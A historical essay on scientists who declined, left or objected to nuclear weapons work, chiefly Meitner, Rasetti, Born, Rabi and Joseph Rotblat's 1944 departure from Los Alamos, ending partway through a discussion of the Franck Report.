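# Scientists who refused or left nuclear weapons work, and the moral authority they gained

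## Who refused or left nuclear weapons work?

During the Second World War the United States, with British and Canadian participation, built the first atomic bombs in a secret programme called the Manhattan Project. Most of the scientists it approached agreed to join, but a handful declined. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, at the end of 1944. Others stayed in their posts and argued against using the bomb on a city. After the war, some scientists refused to help with the hydrogen bomb or advised the government not to build it. Several of these people later campaigned for disarmament, mainly through the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, private meetings that have brought together scientists from East and West since 1957. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

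For scientists who refused to work on the bomb during the war, it is surprisingly hard to connect their later moral standing to that refusal. Admirers tend to credit the refusal, and they may be right about some of the others who refused or left nuclear weapons work.

### From fission to the hydrogen bomb

In December 1938, in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. They could not explain it, because barium is much lighter than uranium. Hahn wrote to his colleague Lise Meitner, a physicist of Jewish descent who had fled to Sweden that summer. She and her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy. They published the explanation in February 1939 and named the process fission. If each splitting nucleus also released neutrons that split others,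 it would start a chain reaction, which could perhaps be used in a bomb. Olivia Campbell writes in an essay for Undark that one pound of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily, has the explosive energy of roughly 8,000 tons of TNT.

Physicists in Germany knew all this too, and fear of a German bomb moved Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt. Many scientists gave the same fear as their reason for joining the Manhattan Project. Towards the end of 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos established that Germany had no chance of producing a bomb (Lamperti, 2012, *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*), but the project continued. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. The project tested its first bomb on 16 July, in the Trinity test, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August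 1949. In January 1950 President Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to ignite fusion and which American scientists had been calling "the Super".

The date of a refusal matters a good deal. In 1943, as far as anyone in Britain or America knew, Hitler might have been about to get the bomb. By December 1944 that reason for working on the bomb was collapsing, and by 1950 the feared opponent was the Soviet Union, which already had atomic weapons.

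### Refusing, leaving and objecting from inside

Scientists who objected to nuclear weapons did so in different ways, though popular accounts often put them all on one list. Brinkhof, in *I Will Have Nothing to Do with a Bomb!*, groups Meitner, who never worked on the bomb, with Szilard, who did more than almost anyone to get the project started, as scientists who opposed it. Some scientists refused an invitation to join the work, while Rotblat accepted one and then left. Others kept working but objected to what the government planned to do with the result. A few years later, some who had helped with the atomic bomb refused to help with the next weapon. Abstention here means declining to do the work, whether by refusing, leaving or stopping short of the next weapon. Inside dissent means objecting to how a weapon is developed or used while continuing to work on it.

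The signatories of the Franck Report are the people most often wrongly counted among those who refused or left nuclear weapons work. In June 1945 seven scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the Manhattan Project, advised against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan and proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited place. They were James Franck, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Szilard (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*). All seven were inside dissenters, who objected to how the government would use the bomb they had helped to make but did not refuse to build it. Seaborg, for example, had helped to discover plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki weapon, and ran the chemistry that extracted it. The signatories could put their case to the Secretary of War because they belonged to the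 project.

Moral authority is the weight people give to someone's judgement of right and wrong because of how that person has acted. Credibility is how far an audience believes a speaker to be both sincere and competent. Access is the ability to reach officials and secret information. A person can have any one of these without the others. The Franck group had access in the summer of 1945 but no public audience, since the army classified their report as top secret. Meitner had a large public audience but knew only what she read about the bomb in the newspapers.

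Whether a refusal changes anything depends partly on replaceability, the degree to which someone else does the declined work anyway. When the Italian physicist Franco Rasetti declined to join a British nuclear team in Montreal, the team still had a physicist trained in his methods, Bruno Pontecorvo, who came from the same research group in Rome. According to *Interview with Franco Rasetti* (Rasetti and Goodstein, 2002), Pontecorvo had also been Rasetti's assistant at Laval University in Quebec for a year.

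Refusing also required knowing what the work was, and secrecy kept most people from knowing. Before he went to Los Alamos, Rotblat did early bomb research at Liverpool under the physicist James Chadwick, who gave him two young assistants. One was a Quaker who had refused to do war work. Rotblat (1985) recalled that the authorities had sent him to the university for academic duties, and that he ended up working on the atomic bomb without anyone being free to tell him.

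### Lise Meitner

Meitner's refusal is the most famous, mainly because of the sentence "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History and the National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* both print it without a source. Accounts that name a source all cite Ruth Lewin Sime's 1996 biography, *Lise Meitner: A Life in Physics*. According to Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes*, which cites page 305, Meitner was invited in 1943 to go to Los Alamos with Frisch and a group of British scientists. The Park Service dates the invitation to 1942, but 1943 is more plausible because the British contingent only began leaving for Los Alamos at the end of that year.

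The quotation traces back to Sime's biography of Meitner, published fifty-three years after the offer and twenty-eight years after her death. The delay is no reason to doubt that Meitner refused, since she spent the war in Stockholm and Sime is the standard authority on her life. But the exact wording comes through a biographer, and people who repeat it as a slogan seldom cite a source closer to 1943.

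Meitner's reason for refusing is reasonably clear. Sime, whom Watkins (2011) quotes in *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb*, attributes the refusal to a deep revulsion. Both Watkins and Campbell connect it with the First World War, when Meitner served with a military hospital and saw what weapons did to people. What she lost by refusing is harder to judge. She gave up the company of her nephew and other physicists at a time when, on Watkins's account, she was facing prejudice against women in Swedish science. Her refusal did not lose her the 1944 Nobel Prize, which went to Hahn without her; Watkins attributes that omission to her sex. Short profiles, such as *The Physicist Who Wanted No Part in a Bomb*, published by the arms-control organisation NTI, mention the refusal and then the prize in the next sentence. Readers could easily assume that one led to the other, though NTI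 does not link them.

In 1945 the public heard almost the opposite of the truth about Meitner. According to Campbell, the Stockholm newspaper *Expressen* suggested that a Jewish scientist had escaped from Germany and passed the secret of the bomb to the Allies, while *Time* called Meitner a "pioneer contributor to the atomic bomb". When she heard about Hiroshima, she went for a five-hour walk. Three days later, on the day Nagasaki was bombed, she spoke with Eleanor Roosevelt on American radio. Women in Peace's *Lise Meitner*, quoting a biography by Patricia Rife, reports that she hoped the bomb would "help to finish this awful war" and that people would turn the new energy to peaceful work. She also said that women had a duty to try to prevent another war. Her remarks were humane, but they didn't denounce the bomb, and a listener could not have guessed from them that she had refused to work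 on it.

When Lise Meitner visited the United States in early 1946, the Women's National Press Club named her Woman of the Year and seated her beside President Truman. According to Campbell, the two agreed that they hoped nobody would use the bomb again. The visit gave her a good opening to campaign against nuclear weapons, but she didn't take it. Instead, she tried to keep her name from being associated with the bomb. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer wanted to portray her in *The Beginning or the End*, a film about the bomb. She told Frisch the script was nonsense from start to finish and refused permission. When the studio hinted at more money, she gave three friends power of attorney so that they could sue if any woman scientist appeared on screen. She was not hostile to the institutions behind the bomb, either. In 1966 she shared the Enrico Fermi Award with Hahn and Strassmann. The award came from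 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which made America's nuclear weapons.

### Franco Rasetti

Rasetti had worked closely with Enrico Fermi in Rome, where their group discovered in 1934 that slow neutrons are unusually good at making elements radioactive. He left Fascist Italy in 1939 to found a physics department at Laval. He refused an offer from the British team that had moved to Montreal to work on nuclear energy out of reach of German bombing.

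There are two quite different accounts of how Rasetti refused. *A nuclear explosion in the soul*, published in uniFOKUS, places the refusal in an office at the University of Montreal in September 1942. The team has offered him a high salary and a prominent position, and when the discussion drags on too long, he says that his answer is no and that it is final. Rasetti himself described a more casual exchange to the archivist Judith Goodstein in 1982. The team asked whether he wanted to work with them, he said he didn't, "and that was that". In his account, nobody put any pressure on him.

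The quiet version is more credible because it is Rasetti's own, though his memory was not perfect. In the same conversation he said Pontecorvo joined the Montreal team at about the time Italy entered the war, in 1940, but the team did not set up in Montreal until more than two years later. In an obituary, the historian of physics Giovanni Battimelli dates the offer to early 1943 (Battimelli (2002), *Franco Rasetti*).

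Battimelli gives two reasons for Rasetti's refusal, without ranking them. Rasetti disliked large, controlled enterprises, and he had ethical objections to using science for destruction. The first reason is plausible, since he built more than sixty Geiger counters by himself and drifted out of physics once it came to depend on big teams. Watkins supports the second, reporting that Rasetti told former colleagues he objected to nuclear research for war. Watkins also quotes his student Larkin Kerwin, who said Rasetti was no pacifist in the ordinary sense but thought war stupid and preferred to stay out of stupid things. Rasetti gave Goodstein no moral reason, but she didn't ask for one. He told her that he had never felt strongly about controversial subjects and liked to talk about matters on which there could be no two opinions.

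The decision does not seem to have harmed him much. He told Goodstein that after the war he had simultaneous offers from three American universities and accepted the one from Johns Hopkins. By then he was more interested in trilobites, extinct sea creatures whose fossils he had started collecting across the river from Quebec City. He eventually gathered more than 50,000 specimens, and later he photographed Alpine flowers. Battimelli quotes him as saying that he had made few decisions he had less reason to regret. But he did not use the decision to seek a public role, and his conversation with Goodstein was not published until 2001, the year he died aged 100.

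### Max Born

Max Born, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, lost his post in Germany under the Nazis and settled in Edinburgh. Watkins writes that Born refused efforts to recruit him to the British bomb project, and quotes him as opposing "war work of this character that seemed so horrible". Born wanted Hitler destroyed, by force if necessary, but thought it detestable to destroy him by killing ordinary people in their homes.

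The evidence for Born's case is the weakest of the four. Watkins doesn't name anyone who approached Born, and he gives no date or reference. He is also careless elsewhere in the article. He writes that all of Fermi's Rome team except Rasetti moved to America and joined the Manhattan Project, but Edoardo Amaldi, a leading member, stayed in Italy, as Rasetti told Goodstein. It seems safe to say that Born disapproved of the work and kept away from it, but it is less certain that anyone made him a definite offer.

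One story about Max Born, if accurate, suggests that a refuser's example had limited influence. When the British project recruited Klaus Fuchs, a young German physicist in Born's department, Born advised him not to go. Fuchs went anyway, ended up at Los Alamos, and passed the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union. He respected Born, but neither that respect nor Born's moral argument outweighed a motive Born did not know about. Helen Smith, an Edinburgh physics student, did give up the subject for law after Hiroshima, and Born held her up as an example to other scientists. But by his own account, she made the decision because of the news from Japan.

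Unlike Meitner and Rasetti, Born later spoke in public. In 1955 he was one of the eleven signatories of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, the appeal against nuclear war that led to the Pugwash Conferences. His refusal may have had nothing to do with his being asked to sign. The organisers wanted eminent scientists, and Born had received the Nobel Prize in Physics the year before, so they had reason enough to ask him without knowing what he had done in the war.

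### Isidor Rabi

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, asked Isidor Rabi to be its associate director, but Rabi turned him down. Rabi already held the equivalent position at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar. In a recollection that Lamperti quotes, he explained that he was very serious about the war and that the Allies could lose it for lack of radar.

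Rabi had other reasons. His wife didn't want to go, and the couple thought the move would be bad for their children. He had also opposed bombing since seeing photographs of a Japanese air raid on Shanghai, because a bomb "falls on the just and the unjust". Lamperti, who admires Rabi, adds that he was not consistent about this. Rabi knew that his radar was helping bombers hit German cities and said he didn't much mind. He later accepted the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki because he thought it had helped end the war quickly, though he believed Japan was beaten without it.

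Rabi put first among his recorded reasons for declining the post that he could do more for the war elsewhere. Robert Bacher, another physicist at the Radiation Laboratory, said many people there thought it crazy to take people off radar for what he called a fool's project. Bacher nevertheless went to Los Alamos himself. Rabi kept his job in Massachusetts but visited Los Alamos as a consultant, so the popular lists are wrong to call him a conscientious refuser.

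Like Rabi, the Canadian physicist Leon Katz refused only the bomb. According to Watkins, he turned down an offer to work on it and continued improving the accuracy of the US Navy's heavy guns for Westinghouse.

Rabi's later career was the most influential of the four. He won the Nobel Prize in 1944, sat on the committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission after the war, opposed the hydrogen bomb there in 1949, and testified for Oppenheimer when the government revoked his security clearance in 1954. But he owed that influence to his physics, his war record and his friendships with the people who had built the bomb, and officials listened to him as an insider. He quite possibly kept his access because his refusal was so partial and so easy to understand as a patriotic choice.

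### Refusal without a campaign

Watkins rightly calls it self-evident that nobody could have built the bomb if no scientist had been willing to work on it. But this is of very little use to a single scientist deciding whether to accept an invitation. Frisch went to Los Alamos without his aunt, Bacher went without Rabi, and Fuchs went against Born's advice. A refusal could have slowed the work only if many others had heard about it and joined in. They could not hear about it during the war, because anyone who announced in 1943 that they had declined to build an atomic bomb would have revealed that somebody was building one.

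After August 1945 that obstacle was gone, but Meitner and Rasetti still made strikingly little use of their refusals, though they had no obligation to do more. Both seem to have wanted mainly to have no part in the bomb, and campaigning against it would have kept them involved. But a refusal brings moral authority only if people know about it, and in 1945 the public believed Meitner had helped make the bomb. Most of the admiration for her refusal has come since her death, from writers like Campbell, who thinks it makes her worthier of commemoration than Oppenheimer.

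Some admirers claim too much. Watkins says we now know the refusers were right, because Germany never built a bomb and the Americans used theirs on Japan, which nobody suspected of having one. Lamperti also wishes the Allies had never started, but he does not see how they could have justified holding back in 1940 or 1941, given what anyone could have known then. His argument is stronger, because Meitner, Rasetti and Born refused for reasons that didn't depend on the German programme. They didn't want to help kill people in that way, or to work in that kind of organisation, and they would presumably have said the same if Hitler had been six months from a weapon. One can admire that or be alarmed by it, but Germany's failure to build a bomb does not show that they had more foresight than their colleagues.

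Of them, only Born tried to make his own position a rule for others. After the war he proposed a code of ethics for scientists, similar to the one doctors have. The secretary of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, told him the society dealt with improving natural knowledge and not with morals.

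## Why did Joseph Rotblat leave Los Alamos?

Joseph Rotblat's reasons, unlike those of Meitner, Rasetti and Born, concerned the German programme. He began work on the bomb in 1939 because he feared that Hitler would get one, and by his own account he left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he learned that Hitler would not. He first told this story publicly forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). His stated motive is probably true, but historians have since found that he got several details wrong and that his departure also suited the British.

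### Joining in order to deter

Rotblat, a Polish Jew, came from Warsaw to Liverpool in April 1939 to spend a year with James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. Chadwick was building a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for nuclear experiments, and Rotblat hoped to build one in Poland afterwards. He had already found in Warsaw that uranium nuclei release neutrons when they split. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, recorded in 1998, he said he then worked out that a chain reaction would take less than a millionth of a second, which meant a huge explosion. He tried not to think about it, and The Independent quotes him comparing himself to "a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease".

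He couldn't ignore it because German physicists could do the same calculation. Over the summer he developed an argument for working on a bomb himself. If Hitler alone had the weapon, he could use it freely and win the war, but if Britain had it too, the threat of retaliation would deter him. *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) reproduces passages from the 1985 article in which Rotblat insisted that he never meant anyone to use the bomb, even against the Germans. By 1985 he thought the argument foolish. A threat of retaliation works only on someone who minds being destroyed, and he could imagine Hitler in the bunker ordering the destruction of London and welcoming the ruin of Germany as a heroic end.

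In August 1939 Rotblat went back to Warsaw to fetch his wife, Tola. He took his rough calculations to his old teacher, the physicist Ludwik Wertenstein. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin, Wertenstein found nothing wrong with them. Rotblat asked whether he should work on such a weapon. Wertenstein said this was a matter for Rotblat's conscience, and that he himself wouldn't do it.

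Tola was recovering from appendicitis and could not travel, so Rotblat returned alone. His biographer Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, says he took the last train that the Germans let through Berlin before they invaded Poland. Poland's rapid defeat convinced him to work on a bomb, and by November he had asked Chadwick for permission to start. Their experiments at Liverpool showed that a bomb was feasible but would take an enormous industrial effort, which was why the British eventually joined the Americans.

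### Ten months in New Mexico

The Americans wanted only British subjects on the British team. In 1943 a policeman came to Rotblat's lodgings to process naturalisation papers he had never applied for. Frisch, Fuchs and other refugees became British overnight, but Rotblat refused because he intended to go home after the war and help rebuild Polish science. The team sailed without him. About two weeks later Chadwick cabled him to follow, as General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, had agreed to make an exception.

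Rotblat probably arrived at Los Alamos at the end of February 1944, not in January as he remembered. In a comment on the historian Wellerstein's (2012) blog post *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, Groves's biographer Stan Norris cites the general's appointment book, which has Rotblat in Groves's Washington office at 8.30 on the morning of 25 February and Groves on the telephone to somebody else by 8.45.

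At Los Alamos, Rotblat joined the cyclotron group under the physicist Robert Wilson and measured the gamma rays that accompany fission. An accident exposed his head and upper body to an estimated 1.5 joules of radiation per kilogram. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* says he was severely ill for days. He also sat on the coordinating council, where the heads of sections reported their progress, so he knew better than most how far the bomb was from completion.

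Rotblat was staying with the Chadwicks when Groves came to dinner in March. According to Rotblat's 1985 article, a long extract of which is on the museum's website as *Rotblat Account*, Groves said that the real purpose in making the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and he felt that an ally was being betrayed. He told Sherwin that he was too stunned to reply and that Chadwick said nothing either. Afterwards, Rotblat mentioned Groves's remark to one colleague at most.

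It is quite believable that Groves held this view, since he testified under oath in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking over the project he regarded Russia as the enemy and ran the project on that basis. His exact words at dinner are less certain. In 1985 Rotblat recalled him saying that the Soviets were the real purpose of the bomb, but in 1989 he recalled him saying that they were one purpose of it, a much milder claim. Rotblat admitted that he might not have the wording right.

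The historian Barton Bernstein has questioned Rotblat's memory of that evening. When Brown suggested to him that Groves might have made the remark to test Rotblat's loyalty, Bernstein replied that the idea "cannot be dismissed, though I'm not prepared to embrace it". A loyalty test would explain why Groves, who was strict about secrecy, spoke this way in front of a Polish citizen he had first interviewed, very briefly, a few weeks before. But Groves liked the Chadwicks and went to their home to relax, so he may just have been careless over dinner. Wellerstein finds the remark plausible but a little "too perfect".

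Rotblat also talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who used to come to his room in the morning to hear the BBC news on Rotblat's special radio. Sometimes Bohr stayed and talked about the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West. Rotblat told Sherwin that until then he had thought only of stopping Hitler. He traced his sense of a scientist's personal responsibility to these conversations, but added that he would have been unhappy at Los Alamos even without them. The scale of the American effort had made him doubt from the start that Germany could match it while fighting a war.

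Norris points out that Rotblat left about eight months after the dinner, and asks what the remark had to do with his leaving. By Rotblat's own account, it was not the deciding factor. A 2005 notice in The New York Review of Books, whose author had exchanged e-mails with him, reports that the remark shocked him but that the news about Germany made him leave. The delay doesn't much weaken this account. He had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he said in 1998 that until late 1944 he couldn't rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut, so it would have been stranger if he had left in April. The delay does rule out the version of the story in which he learned the bomb's real purpose and left immediately.

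### The news about Germany

Rotblat wrote much later in Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads* that the German project had practically folded by 1942, but nobody at Los Alamos knew that at the time. He told Sherwin that he heard in October 1944, when Chadwick visited from Washington and said that, according to intelligence, the Germans were not working on a bomb. A few days later, Rotblat told Chadwick that he wanted to leave.

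Sherwin was surprised by the date Rotblat gave and pressed him on it. The Alsos mission found its direct evidence only after it reached Strasbourg late in the year, and Norris says that Groves was not convinced until the end of November or the beginning of December. Rotblat stood by his date. He said that intelligence had received some information earlier, and that Chadwick told him things that other people at Los Alamos didn't hear.

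As an example, Rotblat recalled that Chadwick had once described to him strange structures that the Germans were building on the coasts of Normandy and Belgium. British intelligence suspected that they were for firing radioactive material at London, and Chadwick asked him to work out whether this was possible. Rotblat calculated that the Germans could not make nearly enough of the material.

October is possible, but he gave that date forty-five years later, and he seems to have been wrong by several weeks about when he arrived. If he was wrong about October too, the decision, the security inquiry and the journey to the ship all happened within about a month.

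### The dossier and the cover story

Chadwick didn't share Rotblat's politics and warned him that leaving would cause a lot of unpleasantness with the Americans, but he took the request to Captain Peer de Silva, the head of security at Los Alamos. De Silva produced a thick file of allegations that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England, fly from there to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb.

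Agents had followed Rotblat for months, but the one real fact they had was that he had been visiting a woman in Santa Fe, Elspeth Bobbs. He said that he was helping someone in distress and that Chadwick knew about every visit, but the visits broke a security rule. The agents had invented much of what they claimed to have overheard, and had given dates for it. Rotblat could show that he was elsewhere on those dates, and de Silva conceded that the file was worthless.

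De Silva still would not let him tell anyone why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened to arrest him if he did. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He really was worried about her; her last letter dated from December 1939. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, he said goodbye to Oppenheimer, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

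Rotblat sailed without his papers. According to the 1985 account, he had packed all his research notes and letters into a box, which Chadwick helped him put on the train from Washington to New York. When Rotblat arrived a few hours later, the box was gone, and nobody ever recovered it. Some people suspect that de Silva took it.

### Did the British push him out?

Brown thinks the British had their own reasons for wanting Rotblat off the project. In Wellerstein's summary of the argument, which Brown made at a meeting in June 2012, Rotblat was "actually pushed out". Several French scientists were working for the project in Canada. Once the Germans had left Paris, they wanted to go home and see their old chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was a known Communist. Groves was afraid they would take secrets with them, and the American and British governments quarrelled over it. Chadwick then had an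 interest in simplifying matters by removing everyone from his team who wasn't British, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen.

Wellerstein places the French dispute in December 1944. If Rotblat asked to leave in October, the dispute can't have prompted his request, though it may well have made Chadwick more willing to let him go. If he asked in December, it would be very hard now to separate the dispute from his principles as causes. Both could be true, since he could have resigned on principle just when his superiors wanted him gone. Either way, the dispute weakens the account in which Rotblat left despite resistance from everyone above him.

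Chadwick also saw "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics in having Rotblat back at Liverpool, according to letters that Brown quotes. Rotblat knew more about cyclotrons than anyone then in England and had "a mass of information" about the equipment at Los Alamos and Chicago. Chadwick wanted him to revive the Liverpool department and collate the nuclear data that British scientists would bring back from America. These plans make it hard to see his departure as either the expulsion of a security risk or a complete break with the Manhattan Project.

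Rotblat had not heard from his wife, Tola, for five years, and the war in Europe was nearing its end. He warned readers in 1985 that he had left out "extraneous personal elements" and that this didn't make them unimportant. The cover story may explain more of his decision than he liked to say. Brown concluded in 2025 that the circumstances were "far more complicated than the moralistic account" Rotblat gave, "but no less noble". That seems fair if one accepts that Rotblat asked to leave and that he asked because of the news about Germany. Mixed motives make his departure weaker evidence of his beliefs, though he could still have held them.

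Martin Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that documents in Rotblat's archive are inconsistent with parts of his account. Most awkwardly, Rotblat said the missing box held all his documents, but the Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge has many of his personal papers from Los Alamos. He may have carried some of them separately, or, at seventy-six, he may have remembered losing many papers as losing all of them. The discrepancy doesn't bear on why he left, but it does suggest that one shouldn't trust his memory of 1944 on details that nobody can check.

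Rotblat's motive is hard to check, because de Silva made sure that his colleagues heard a different explanation. His consistency supports his account, since he told the story in 1985, 1989, 1998 and 2005 and said each time that he decided to leave because of the news about Germany. He also admitted unflattering things, such as staying for months in a job he already thought unjustified. If he had invented a moral stand, he would probably have said that he left sooner.

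### Why his colleagues stayed

Many of the scientists at Los Alamos had joined for the same reason as Rotblat, but almost all of them carried on after Germany was out of the race. Rotblat talked to them about this before he announced his decision, and to many of them again later. He wrote that the reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity. After years of work on the theory, they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and they thought the debate about its use could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed with him that the project should have stopped but feared that speaking up alone would hurt their careers.

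Rotblat thought the scientists with a conscience were a minority. He believed most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide what to do with it. That is a harsh judgement on several hundred people, and he offered no evidence for the proportions.

Rotblat was more forgiving in the National Security Archive interview, where he blamed the psychology of war. He said people had wanted the weapon as a deterrent, but news of how Japan treated its prisoners made them think they might have to use it. He believed this happened even to Oppenheimer.

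Rotblat's most disturbing example, which Miller quotes, is a letter that Oppenheimer sent to Enrico Fermi in May 1943 about poisoning food with radioactive strontium. Oppenheimer advised against trying it unless they could poison enough food to kill half a million men. Rotblat was sure that the same scientists would have found the plan barbaric in peacetime. He wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently himself if it all happened again.

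Robert Wilson is the closest comparison, because he ran the group Rotblat worked in. As *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle* points out, he had qualms but kept working on the bomb to the end. He regretted it, and in the 1980 documentary *The Day After Trinity* he said he would like to think he could have stopped when Germany surrendered, thought it over and walked away. He could not understand why he hadn't. As far as he could remember, the idea of leaving had not been in the air.

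Wilson's explanation for staying was that leaving hadn't occurred to him, which isn't among the reasons Rotblat listed, such as curiosity and saving American lives. The silence that de Silva imposed probably helped keep Wilson from considering it. Rotblat, a member of Wilson's own group, had decided that there was no reason to go on without a German bomb, but the group believed he was leaving because he was anxious about his wife.

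Sherwin asked Rotblat what had made him different. Rotblat said that in any large group someone is bound to be at the extreme. He also felt more responsible than most, because nobody had recruited him. As far as he knew in 1939, he had started the British work on the bomb himself.

Leaving was arguably easier for Rotblat because he answered to Chadwick rather than Oppenheimer, had a laboratory waiting for him in Liverpool, and wasn't planning a career in America. A young American physicist at Los Alamos would have had more to fear from leaving.

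### What leaving cost and what it changed

There is no sign that his departure delayed the bomb. The Trinity test took place less than seven months after he sailed. The hardest problem in 1944 was implosion, in which shaped explosives called lenses squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Rotblat, who had been measuring gamma rays, told Sherwin that implosion was not his field. His example could not have slowed the work by leading others to quit either, because nobody knew why he had left.

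The immediate consequences for Rotblat were the loss of his papers, the strain of being accused of spying and decades under suspicion. In 1950 the FBI found Elspeth Bobbs in California and asked her about a story that he had left her a blank cheque to finance a communist cell, which she flatly denied.

Leaving did very little harm to Rotblat's career. He ran nuclear research at Liverpool, and when Chadwick returned, he found the department in better shape than he had expected and gave Rotblat most of the credit. The two agreed to build a synchrocyclotron, a more powerful kind of accelerator. Rotblat won a very large government grant for it and chose to put the machine in the crypt of an unfinished Catholic cathedral.

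In March 1945, Rotblat learned in a letter from his brother-in-law that the Nazis had murdered Tola in the extermination camp at Belzec. Her death had nothing to do with his leaving Los Alamos. Six members of his family had survived, and to get them out of Poland he applied for the British citizenship he had refused in 1943.

Rotblat stayed in nuclear physics for five more years after leaving Los Alamos, though his 1985 article passes quickly from the bomb to his decision to work in medicine. Wellerstein reports Brown's point that during this time Rotblat taught the subject to people he knew would go on to work for the British atomic programme. According to Brown, Rotblat resolved after Hiroshima to leave the field and to campaign against nuclear weapons. But he did not apply for a medical post until 1949, when he sought the chair of physics at the medical college of St Bartholomew's Hospital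 in London. He took it up in 1950.

That second move hurt his career. The dean of the medical college opposed him, and the college delayed his appointment on pretexts, including that he was overqualified to teach physics to medical students. Chadwick tried hard to keep him in nuclear physics. Rotblat told Brown in 1994 that, as a last resort, Chadwick told him he was close to election to the Royal Society but would never be elected if he went to the hospital. "He was right," Rotblat said. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who was old and ill, heard about this and took up his case, and the Society elected Rotblat the following year, when he was eighty-six. The one clear professional penalty in his story therefore came from leaving nuclear physics for a hospital, not from leaving Los Alamos.

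### Was he the only one?

Nearly everyone who writes about Rotblat says that nobody else did what he did. The physicist John Holdren, who as a member of the *Bulletin*'s board had pressed Rotblat to write the 1985 article, writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat alone left the project on moral grounds once it became clear that the Germans would fail. *Shadow of the Bomb*, Marnham's review of Brown's biography, calls him the only scientist who left Los Alamos, which is literally wrong. Edward Condon, the associate director, resigned in 1943 after a few weeks, though he objected to Groves's security rules and not to the bomb.

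Rotblat may well have been the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on principle, but this would be very hard to prove. The notice in The New York Review of Books sensibly includes the qualifier "as far as I know". Thousands of people worked on the project, many left before the end, and the official reason for Rotblat's own departure was a family matter. If he had died in 1984, before he wrote his article, he would probably be remembered as a physicist who went home because he missed his wife. If anyone else left on principle and accepted a similar cover story, the record would show only the cover story.

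## What did the Franck Report's signatories do, and did anyone listen?

The seven signatories of the Franck Report put their views in writing and stayed in their jobs. By the spring of 1945 their laboratory in Chicago, which had built the first nuclear reactor, had finished most of its work, and its scientists had time to think about the world after the war. Scientists at Los Alamos had no such lull. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that the physicist Richard Feynman told the BBC shortly before his death that in the race against the clock he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

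James Franck, the group's chair, was a German refugee who had won the 1925 Nobel Prize in Physics. Szilard had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted Einstein's warning to Roosevelt. Nickson was a doctor in the biology division. Rabinowitch wrote most of the text, but he later said the emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan came from Franck and Szilard.

### A committee that had already decided

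The seven addressed their report to the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up in May 1945 to advise on the bomb and on postwar atomic energy. Its eight members were mostly officials and science administrators, advised by a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes General Groves as saying that the committee's purpose was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show that the War Department had not decided alone.

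On 1 June the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant with workers' homes around it. Byers reports that historians believe Truman made his decision later that day, after talking to James Byrnes, his representative on the committee. The seven finished their report on 11 June, ten days after the committee made its recommendation.

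The seven signatories may not have known that the committee had already recommended using the bomb. Compton told his senior staff in Chicago about the committee. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says that he also passed on its conclusions, but Byers thinks that he didn't mention the recommendation to bomb. She is probably right. In their preamble, the signatories welcomed the committee as a sign that the government had recognised the problem. If they had known about the recommendation, they would surely have argued against it directly.

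### The argument of the report

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes et al., 1945) discussed the arms race that might follow the war more than it discussed Japan. Its premise was that America could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. The British knew almost as much as the Americans did, the French would catch up quickly, and Russian physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. Cornering the world's uranium would not preserve the monopoly, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and almost certainly had some.

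The seven did not think the United States could rely on having more and better bombs than anyone else, because no other kind of warfare gave the attacker such an advantage. A rival who feared being outnumbered might be tempted to strike first, and could hide bombs in every major American city and set them off together. The only defence they could think of was to scatter the country's people and factories so widely that no area of 500 square miles would be worth attacking. They knew this was drastic, and said they raised it to show what the country would face without an international agreement.

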